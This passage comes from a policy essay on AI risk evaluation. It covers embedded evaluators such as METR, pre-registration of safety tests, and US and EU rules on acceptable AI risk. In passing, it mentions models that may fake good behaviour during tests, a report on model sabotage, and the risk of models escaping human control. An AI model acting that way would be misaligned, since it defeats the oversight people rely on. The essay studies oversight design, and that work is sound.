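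Bak-Coleman sees the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum. Page Hedley, for example, worked at OpenAI, a university centre and a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety before co-founding Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman examines. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the funder was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would be suspicious, even if every employee had sold their oil shares.

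METR's defenders can answer that its funding is now broad. According to METR, its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not obviously depend on any single company or donor to survive. The career ties also exist partly because few people have the expertise Anthropic asks for, such as understanding how a model may fake good behaviour during a test.

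These replies make deliberate bias less likely but do less to address shared assumptions, since people who trained together may all consider the same risks normal. Including some evaluators from outside the field, such as experts in nuclear safety or financial fraud, would help counter those assumptions, even if they needed a year to learn the subject.

### Inspectors, examiners and auditors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where regulators' staff sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. SE Gyges calls the comparison a "malicious lie". That goes too far, because Amodei didn't claim that the evaluators have the same powers as bank examiners, but examiners do have far more. They work for the government, and a bank can't refuse them entry or end their visit because it dislikes a finding. The regulator can also order the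 bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish.

METR's position is better for the public than that of American bank examiners in one respect. The examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors rarely learn what the examiners thought of their bank. That secrecy is tolerable because the regulator can act on the findings itself. An AI evaluator without legal powers has influence only if others hear its conclusions, so each redaction weakens its influence more than it would an examiner's.

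Bak-Coleman thinks the model comes from nuclear power, where resident inspectors work permanently at reactor sites. They too are government employees, and their agency can shut down a reactor. Each plant's licence sets conditions, so an inspector can check, for example, whether a pump works as required. AI has few such requirements. Cotra, who works at METR, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might escape human control. A government inspector with full legal powers would have the same problem.

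The comparison with financial auditors suits Accenture best, since companies also choose and pay their auditors. The law limits what else auditors may sell to a client, and they can be liable for negligent work. They also check accounts against detailed standards, whereas AI companies, as Cotra observes, do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor has no equivalent of an accounting rule for judging whether a risk is "low".

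In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now heads the auditing institute AVERI, and his co-authors proposed grading audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. Higher levels require deeper access, cover more of the organisation and rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth level, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them, so that governments could rely on the results in a treaty.

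By this description, OpenAI's pilots belong near the bottom of the scale. METR's work at Anthropic ranks somewhat higher because of METR's access, but far from the top because Anthropic can withdraw that access. Such labels would stop companies from using the word "independent" for very different arrangements, but they would show only how far to trust a claim. Even if auditors at the fourth level confirmed that a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, readers would still have to decide whether that is too much.

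### Have evaluators judged acceptability, or changed a decision?

METR has mostly judged how large a risk is. In its May review, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated any important field persuaded it. It did not assess whether the benefits justified the remaining risk, or whether the people exposed had any say. METR says its purpose is to help the public, governments and companies make informed decisions, which leaves the decision to them.

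METR came closer to judging whether risk was acceptable in November, when it questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator who raises that question is checking whether the company is following its own rules, even if the evaluator doesn't question the rules themselves.

Evaluators have had a visible effect on companies' reports. METR found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to revise the text. METR published its original review beside an updated one and advised readers to use the original. Publishing both is good practice, because otherwise a company could correct its errors during the review and appear never to have made them. METR (2026) had also published separate assessments of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its model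 Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

Better reports are useful, but a company can improve a report without changing its plans. OpenAI says in a description of its external testing that outside assessments have shaped its decisions about model releases. That may well be true, but it is OpenAI's own account, and a company could credit an evaluator for a safeguard it had already planned. No public case appears to show an embedded evaluator stopping or delaying a release. It is early to expect one, since Transluce's pilot was to begin only in December and Apollo's had months left. Outsiders will recognise such a case more easily if the company has announced beforehand which findings would lead it to delay a release.

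## What would pre-registration fix in an analysis of acceptable AI risk?

Pre-registration means making a public, dated record of a study's questions, methods and decision rules before anyone knows the results. If researchers must register every study when they begin it, outsiders can notice when one is never published, as happened with many failed antidepressant trials. Requiring researchers to specify the analysis in advance also lets outsiders see whether they changed the question after seeing the results. Medicine, psychology and European food regulation have all tried some form of pre-registration, with encouraging results, though other changes could explain part of them.

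### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure for judging a treatment. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Before publication, researchers had registered the outcome measures for all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry.

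Researchers who measure many things can often find one that improved. Twelve of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had not registered a primary outcome, they could have presented that measure as the main result, and the success rate might have stayed close to its old level.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Placebos were used in 64% of the later trials and 60% of the earlier ones, so the later comparisons were no tougher. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because a new drug has less room to help patients who already receive good treatment. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials.

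The outcomes that trials measured changed too. In Kaplan and Irvin's list of outcomes, ten of the 17 early successes were on measurements such as blood pressure, weight or artery width. Most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which may be harder for a drug to reduce. This change doesn't account for the drop, because the success rate also fell among trials that counted such events, from seven of 14 before 2000 to one of 21 afterwards.

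The timing of registration is a bigger problem for the comparison. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry opened, so their researchers must have registered them while the work was under way, though possibly before seeing any results. Other reforms, including stricter reporting rules at journals, also arrived at about the same time, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall.

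### Registered reports and switched outcomes

Psychologists have tried a stricter system, the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before the results exist. Authors then have little to gain from a positive finding, and editors can't reject a study because it found nothing. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

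Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that the gap of 52 percentage points arises partly because registered reports reduce selective publication, false positives or both. Psychologists may also choose the format for claims they doubt, such as earlier findings they want to check, and those claims would fail more often in any format. So the gap probably overstates the bias.

Still, 96% is too high to be a fair record of honest research. Suppose that nine in ten hypotheses were true, that studies detected a true effect 80% of the time, and that they wrongly found an effect in 5% of the other cases. The share of positive results would be:

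0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 72.5%

Ordinary registration is weaker because it works only if somebody compares the plan with the published paper. Mathieu and colleagues did this for medical trials in 2009. Of 147 trials with a clear and timely registration, 46 had published outcomes that differed from the registered ones. They could tell which way the change went in 23 of those cases, and 19 of the changes favoured a statistically significant result. The journals had published these papers even though anyone could look up the original outcomes.

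### The EU's register of safety studies

Since March 2021, companies have had to tell EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, about each safety study they commission to support an application, for example to sell a pesticide or a new food. Article 32b of the EU's General Food Law (EUR-Lex) requires them to give the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. Laboratories in the EU must report the same study separately, so a company would need its laboratory to break the law too in order to hide an unwelcome study.

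The penalty is delay. If a company relies on a study without having notified EFSA of it, and has no valid excuse, its application is invalid. It can apply again, but EFSA starts checking the new application only six months after the company notifies it of the study. A company that leaves out a notified study faces the same wait after submitting it. If EFSA discovers the omission during its assessment, it suspends its deadline until six months after it receives the missing data.

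*Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) examined whether pesticide companies had also given EU authorities 35 studies of harm to the developing brain that they had submitted to the US regulator. The companies had not disclosed nine of them, although European law already required it. The paper identified an actual or potential effect on regulation for seven of the nine. The notification duty does not apply to old studies like these, and it covers laboratories outside the EU only where an agreement provides for it.

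Regulators enforce the duty to notify studies. EFSA (2024) counted 26,473 notified studies by November 2024. Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues (2025), in *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation*, found that EFSA had rejected 30 of 292 applications for new foods because the applicants broke the notification rules. The table shows these rejections as a share of all applications submitted each year.

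| Year of application | Applications | Rejected over notification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 55 | 13 | 24% |
| 2022 | 39 | 10 | 26% |
| 2023 | 34 | 7 | 21% |

Rejections fell by almost half, but mostly because companies submitted fewer applications. Rejection took 297 days on average, so with the six-month penalty a company could lose well over a year. Le Bloch and colleagues work for a company that sells services to food businesses, and they consider the whole approval process too slow. After a complaint about how the EU penalises late notification, the European Ombudsman (2024) found no maladministration.

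These figures don't show whether the rule has made safety assessments less biased, and nobody appears to have compared the results of company studies before and after 2021. The register also records that a study exists without fixing how the company will analyse it, so a company could still notify a test on a strain of rat that barely responds to the chemical. The EU nevertheless plans to extend the idea to many other chemicals, whose safety studies companies must notify from 2 November 2027. The regulation is also on EUR-Lex, and member states will set the penalties.

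### Safety frameworks as rules announced in advance

A frontier safety framework resembles a pre-registration because the company announces what it will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. Of the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had stated conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting development.

Most of these rules are loose. One of OpenAI's thresholds applies if a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Without a number for "meaningful" or "severe", a company can run its tests first and decide afterwards what the words require. OpenAI does fix the baseline as the tools available in 2021. This is a strength because the threshold would otherwise become harder to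 reach each time a competitor released a better model.

All twelve companies provide for revising their frameworks. By December 2025, OpenAI was on its second version and Google DeepMind on its third. The usual reason, according to METR, is that developers learn more about the risks and improve their tests. That is sensible, but a company also learns how close its own models are to the thresholds.

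These motives can become hard to separate, as in the case of Anthropic's framework. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. It narrowed the group of insiders those protections had to stop from stealing a model. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but the company adopted it just as it needed to comply.

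According to GovAI, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, mainly because of a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

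The argument about competitors is serious, because if the most careful developer stopped alone, the others might soon build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the promise in 2023 and made it conditional, for example by promising a pause that would end if a rival released a comparable model. Version 3.0 has an appendix on Anthropic's commitments related to competitors, so the company has now stated some of those conditions in advance.

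According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth much. The framework did work as a record, because Anthropic published the change with a date and reasons, and readers could compare it with the old text. But it did not constrain Anthropic, which could withdraw its own promise. Critics who punish only broken promises give companies a reason to make vague ones, since a company with a vaguer framework would have had nothing to withdraw.

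Anthropic then issued three more versions in about three months, the last on 26 May, according to its list of current and prior versions. Frequent updates aren't necessarily a bad sign, but a six-week test could begin under one version and end under another. A company should therefore register the rules for an analysis separately and keep them fixed until it is complete.

### A draft registration

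The table lists what an AI company could record before it tests whether a model helps novices with biological weapons. The entries are invented and show only how specific a registration would have to be.

| Item | Example entry | Change it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as those without it | Choosing a trigger that the result happens not to cross |
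| Baseline | Novices with a search engine and no AI model | Comparing the model with a competitor's |
| Harms and benefits | Deaths and injuries from attacks, and medical gains in the first year, with the people affected by each | Adding benefits after a bad result |
| Expert panel | Nine named experts, chosen by an outside body | Replacing the most worried members |
| Estimation method | The median of the experts' private estimates | Switching to whichever average is lower |
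| Decision for each outcome | Below the threshold, release with normal safeguards. At or above it, hold the model while the panel estimates the risk | Reinterpreting a failed test as a minor concern |
| Log of changes | Date, reason, and whether anyone had seen results | Editing the plan without telling readers |

If the model crossed the threshold, the company would have to stop and have the panel estimate how much the model would raise the chance of an attack with safeguards in place. Crossing the threshold would not settle whether the risk is acceptable, so the company would compare the estimate with a registered limit and delay the release if the estimate was above it. If the estimate was below the limit, the company would still have to weigh the registered harms and benefits, using values it had fixed beforehand for the break-even calculation.

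The method for combining expert opinions may look like a technicality, but it can decide the result. Suppose that the limit is 0.3 percentage points a year and that nine experts estimate the model's added risk, in percentage points, as follows:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 3

The median is 0.1, below the limit, but the mean is about 0.47, above it, mainly because of one very worried expert. A company could defend the median because it limits the influence of a single mistaken person, or the mean because the most worried expert may have noticed a danger that the others missed. A reader should be suspicious of either defence if the company chose the method after seeing the nine numbers.

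The registration also needs to cover invalid tests. If too few novices finish, or the equipment breaks, the company should treat the threshold as crossed until it has repeated the test. Otherwise it could release the model because an invalid test had found no problem.

Some details should stay private, since a full description of the task might help an attacker. The company could file the complete plan with a regulator or outside evaluator and publish a version without the dangerous parts. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. The EU register also delays publication, and EFSA makes notified studies public only after it has received the application and decided what to disclose.

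### Ten successes without the model, 23 with it

Suppose the company gives 50 novices a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to making a weapon. Working without the model, ten succeed. Another 50 novices have the model, and 23 of them succeed. The success rates are 20% and 46%, so the rise is:

46% ÷ 20% = 2.3

The result crosses the registered threshold of a twofold rise, so the company must hold the model. Without registration, managers might decide after seeing the figures that a model is dangerous only if at least half of novices succeed with it. At 46%, the model would fall just short, and the company could release it.

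There is a case for the 50% rule, because an absolute rate shows something that a ratio does not. A rise from 1% to 2% is also a doubling, but nearly every novice would still be unable to finish. A report that used the rule could have a sound experiment, correct figures and a reasonable argument for the threshold, and readers would still have no sign that the company had picked the rule after seeing the result.

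Even the registered rule needs more detail, because 50 people in each group is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.3-fold rise runs from about 1.2 to 4.3. The company could read the threshold in three ways:

- **Best estimate.** The measured rise is 2.3, so the model crosses the threshold.
- **Proof of danger.** The model crosses only if the whole interval is above two. It does not, because the interval starts at 1.2.
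- **Proof of safety.** The model crosses unless the whole interval is below two. It does, because the interval extends to 4.3.

Under the rule that requires proof of danger, the company would have to stop only if at least 36 of the 50 novices with the model succeeded. That rule also gives the company a reason to run a small test, since a test with fewer people has a wider interval and is less likely to prove anything. Requiring proof of safety instead would give it a reason to run a larger one.

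Changing the baseline could also reverse the verdict. If a third group used a competitor's model and 18 of its 50 members succeeded, the new model's success rate would be only about 1.3 times as high as that group's. A company that switched to this comparison could truthfully report a modest increase. If the company had registered its baseline, it could still report both comparisons, but the decision would depend on the one it named beforehand.

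### How a company could still get around it

A company could test the model in secret before registering anything. Suppose that the true rise is right at the threshold, so that each test has about an even chance of falling below it. If the company ran four tests privately, then registered the plan and presented the best run as new, the chance of having at least one reassuring result would be:

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

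A company could also use private trials to find a task at which the model happens to be unhelpful, then register an honest test of that task. To prevent this, the EU requires the laboratory to report each study too. The same rule would work for AI companies when an outside evaluator runs the test, but companies run many tests entirely in-house. An evaluator embedded in the company could search its records for unregistered runs if it had wide enough access.

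A company might register that it will delay a model that offers "meaningful" help to novices, which would leave it free to interpret any result as it liked. It could catch this vagueness before the test by giving the plan and several invented results to a few outsiders and asking what the plan requires in each case. If they disagreed about whether 23 successes should delay the release, the plan would need rewriting.

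Fast-changing models pose a more awkward problem, because the company may retrain a model or alter its safeguards between the test and the release. A plan could list which changes require a new test. Tests can also become too easy, as Anthropic's most concrete ones did. The company could register a rule that when a model scores near the maximum, it will treat the threshold as crossed until it has a harder test. Without that rule, it could rely on its own judgement just when the models had become more capable.

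A rigid plan could also make a company overlook unexpected dangers. The Vioxx trial compared the drugs' effects on the stomach, but its most important finding concerned the heart. One solution is to accept unregistered findings as grounds for delaying a release but never for justifying one. The rule is lopsided because the company usually gains from releasing the model, which gives it more reason to search for reassuring evidence afterwards. The rule would sometimes delay a safe model because of a chance finding, but a second test could correct that mistake.

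Pre-registration is least effective against a biased choice that the company openly registers at the start. For example, the company might set its threshold at a tenfold rise in novices' success rate. If 20% of novices succeed without the model, the rate can rise at most fivefold, to 100%, so no model could cross that threshold. An auditor who checked only for changes to the plan would find none.

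Pre-registration would at least let critics see such a threshold before the result, when it would be easier for the company to change. The EU has a similar process for companies that want to renew an approval. The company must describe how it plans to run its studies, and EFSA then invites public comments and advises on the design. But the roughly 130 consultations EFSA had held by November 2024 drew fewer than 50 comments in total, while a single consultation on its draft assessment of glyphosate, a well-known product, drew 465. An AI registry would probably have to pay specialists to examine companies' plans, because few people will volunteer to criticise a test before anyone has run it.

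## Who should set the acceptable level of risk, and what does the law require?

Registering a threshold in advance does not stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. One proposal is for developers to estimate the risk, because they hold the models and the records, and for someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable. Aircraft makers already work to a limit that the FAA chose. In EU food safety, EFSA assesses pesticides, and the European Commission and member states decide whether to approve them.

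### The 1983 report

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which the US National Research Council published in 1983, is the classic statement of this division. Companies had complained that regulators chose a policy on a chemical first and then wrote an assessment to fit it. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, wanted a central panel of scientists outside the agencies to do the assessments, and Congress asked for a study of such proposals.

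The council's committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Scientists ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter, then combine the answers into an estimate of the risk. Risk management means deciding what to do about that risk, given the costs, the alternatives and public values. The committee recommended that agencies keep assessment distinct from management and put each assessment in writing before they decide. Critics could then tell whether they disagreed with an agency's science or with its priorities.

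The committee advised against moving the assessments to a separate organisation because the main problem was sparse data, which a reorganisation would not fix. The committee also listed about fifty points at which assessors must choose between plausible assumptions, such as whether to count benign tumours along with malignant ones. Scientific evidence could not settle these choices, so the committee wanted agencies to publish guidelines for making them consistently.

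The 1983 committee was dividing work within public agencies. But the proposal for AI would leave the risk estimate, including all the choices made in producing it, to a company that benefits from a low estimate.

### Belt buckles and rat livers

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot keep values out of their conclusions. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug was free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects.

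The same reasoning applies to a verdict that an AI model is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly holding back a safe one. The company should then hold the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds:

1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%. Someone who says only that a model "is safe" has chosen a cut-off, perhaps without noticing.

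Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability instead of a verdict and let others decide what to do about it. This is good advice for AI developers, who could give a range of probabilities instead of calling a risk "low". Some value judgements would remain, though, because the probability depends on earlier decisions about the evidence.

Heather Douglas showed this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using research on dioxin, a toxic by-product of some industrial processes. In a 1978 study, pathologists had to judge which growths in rats' livers were cancerous. In 1990, a group paid by the paper industry, which faced costly limits on dioxin, re-examined the study's slides and counted fewer cancers. When a slide is borderline, wrongly calling a growth cancerous could lead to unnecessary regulation, while missing a cancer could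 leave people exposed. People who grade AI tests face similar choices when a model gives a novice partly correct advice about laboratory work.

In later work, Douglas accepts that values must help decide how much evidence is enough, but rejects believing something because it would be convenient. A developer may demand strong evidence before calling a model dangerous and explain why false alarms are harmful, but it may not count the revenue from a release as evidence that the model is safe.

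Separating the job of setting the risk limit from the job of estimating the risk is still worthwhile. A company that doesn't control the limit cannot raise it after an awkward result, and outsiders can criticise the limit without access to the model. But the separation can't be complete, so whoever sets the limit should also set rules for the choices that affect the estimate most, such as how to grade borderline answers and what to assume when a test fails.

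### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a public level of acceptable risk after the accident at Three Mile Island. It held workshops in 1981, published a draft for comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years, and adopted the final safety goals in August 1986.

The commission began with two goals in words. People near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no greater than that from competing ways of generating electricity. It then gave each kind of death a number. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Other accidents killed about five Americans in 10,000 each year, so the limit was:

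5/10,000 × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million per year

Under the 1986 goals, the added risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles of a nuclear plant should also be at most 0.1% of the risk from other causes, or about two in a million per year. The Reactor Safety Study's charts had left out slow deaths from cancer.

Because such small risks are hard to estimate, the commission later endorsed a simpler target of no more than one severe core accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Koessler and colleagues recommend capability thresholds for AI that would serve the same purpose.

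The goals have limits as a model. They are aims, so a plant does not lose its licence simply because an estimate exceeds one. Five appointed commissioners chose the 0.1% and could have defended 1% or 0.01%, but the figure is public and anyone can dispute it.

The nuclear goals would be extremely strict if a regulator applied them to AI. A disaster that killed everyone would add its full probability to each person's risk of death, so the accident goal would allow at most a one-in-two-million chance per year. Jones's economic models allowed a one-off risk of 1.9% to 57%. The gap is large partly because Jones counted enormous benefits from AI, while the accident goal does not depend on how useful the electricity is. A regulator would need to decide whether large benefits to some people can justify a larger risk to everyone.

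### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The Act does not set an acceptable level of this risk. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The code is voluntary, as its drafters explain in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *AI Act Documents*, and companies can show compliance in other ways.

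A company that signs the code's safety chapter commits to specifying and justifying criteria for acceptable risk, and to using them to decide whether to proceed. The usual method is to define risk tiers by what a model can do and to leave a safety margin. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company sets the acceptable level itself but must define measurable tiers beforehand so that it can't adjust its tolerance just before a release. It can still amend its framework between models if it records the change and the reasons.

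The code also asks for independent outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. There are two main exceptions:

- **A similar model.** The company can skip outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment.
- **No evaluator.** It can go ahead without one if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

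The second exception is reasonable because a small company shouldn't have to abandon a model when every evaluator is busy. But few organisations can do this work, so companies might use the exception often. A company could also discourage evaluators by offering them poor access.

The code requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and sound information security. The EU's AI Office is developing a scoring system to judge their qualifications and independence, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, explains that evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The experts suggested changes to the scoring system's criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office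 chose the organisations partly for their experience in evaluating models, so it may later score some of them under the rules they discussed.

If the office adds the scores together, an evaluator could make up for weak independence with strong technical skill. Requiring a minimum score for each would prevent that. The criteria concern influence by the developer and may not cover a donor who owns shares in several AI companies.

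Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If it rejected a company's criteria as too lax, it would in effect be setting a maximum level of risk. Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks but have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public might therefore learn little about the disputed criteria.

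### California and New York

In 2024, California legislators tried to set a limit on risk with SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm and required outside audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires companies to publish information.

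California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

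Nobody outside the company has to check any of this before publication. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but SB 53 does not require the company to hire any. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply by writing that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk it considers unimportant. The group campaigns for stricter rules, and publishing such a statement would embarrass a company. But the objection is correct about the level of risk, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for it.

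SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This might apply to a company that, like Exxon, held one estimate internally and gave the public another, but it would rarely apply to one that chose optimistic assumptions. A company can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the removal where possible and keep the original for five years, so investigators could later compare the two versions.

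In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a version of New York's RAISE Act that required an annual independent audit. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the New York State Senate's text of the replacement, the duties on developers closely follow California's and no longer include an audit.

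New York's law creates an office in the state's financial regulator to administer it, and large developers must share the cost. The companies therefore pay for oversight without choosing who does it. Privately held developers must tell the office who owns at least 5% of them, which could help it spot an evaluator that receives donations from a developer's major investor. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company violates its own framework.

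Both states define a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Their legislators have therefore decided how severe a harm must be to count as a catastrophe, but have not set an acceptable probability of one.

### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would define risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House with Democratic support.

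A large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay for the audit. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their safeguards met the definition.

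The definition is close to the earlier break-even test for releasing an AI system, and it leaves the same values unspecified. Two verifiers who agreed on the chance of disaster could still reach opposite verdicts if one valued the benefits more, and a company that could choose between them would have good reason to hire the one who did. The definition also does not address whether the people who benefit are the ones at risk, or whether a short delay would be better than either release or a ban.

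The bill partly protects against lenient verifiers. To get a licence, a verifier must show independence from the AI industry and submit its methods for approval, so it could not invent them after seeing a result. It loses the licence if models it has verified fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This resembles the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, but the feedback would be much slower, because nobody can re-measure a catastrophic risk ten days later. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

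An earlier draft of the bill relied on private audits and gave no agency the power to block releases, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. As introduced, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a full finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, adds that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. A state that found the federal verifiers too lenient therefore could not require stricter ones.

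Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where auditors were lenient because factories chose them. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

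Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" that it had advocated openly since June, and after the criticism it said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion were already in state law, so Anthropic did not invent them for its convenience. But it was still a developer helping to write the test for when a government may overrule developers, much as British American Tobacco had worked on the EU's rules for justifying new laws.

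Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted a third approach, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Under a duty of care, judges and juries often decide how much risk was reasonable, usually after someone has been harmed.

The table shows where the main rules stood in early December 2026.

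| Rule | Who sets the acceptable level | Required outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, in advance and with reasons | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary, though the AI Act behind it is binding |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | None before publication | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | None before publication, but a new office oversees compliance | In force from January 2027 |
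| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets a general test, and licensed verifiers apply it | Yearly audit, plus a verifier for the largest developers | Not passed, and lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 |

### Who should choose the level?

Developers know their models best and can revise a risk limit quickly. If they have to justify the limit in public, critics can at least challenge their reasons. The main objection to letting developers set the limit is that they keep the profits but share the harm with people who never agreed to it. Even if critics show that the developers' reasons are poor, they have no power to change the decision.

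A regulator can compare companies and hold them all to one limit, so a careful company does not lose business to a careless one. But regulators face political and commercial pressure too. Britain's drug-appraisal body, NICE, long used a public limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year. In December 2025, after drug companies complained about prices and cut back investment, the British government agreed in a deal with the United States to raise the limit to between £25,000 and £35,000. The higher limit may be justified, and because it was public, everyone could see the change. An AI regulator whose government wants a strong AI industry would face similar pressure.

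Legislators have the best claim to decide for everyone, since voters can remove them, but they tend to write limits that are either vague or too rigid. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the ban came to cover pesticide residues with tiny estimated risks. Congress did not replace it for pesticides until 1996.

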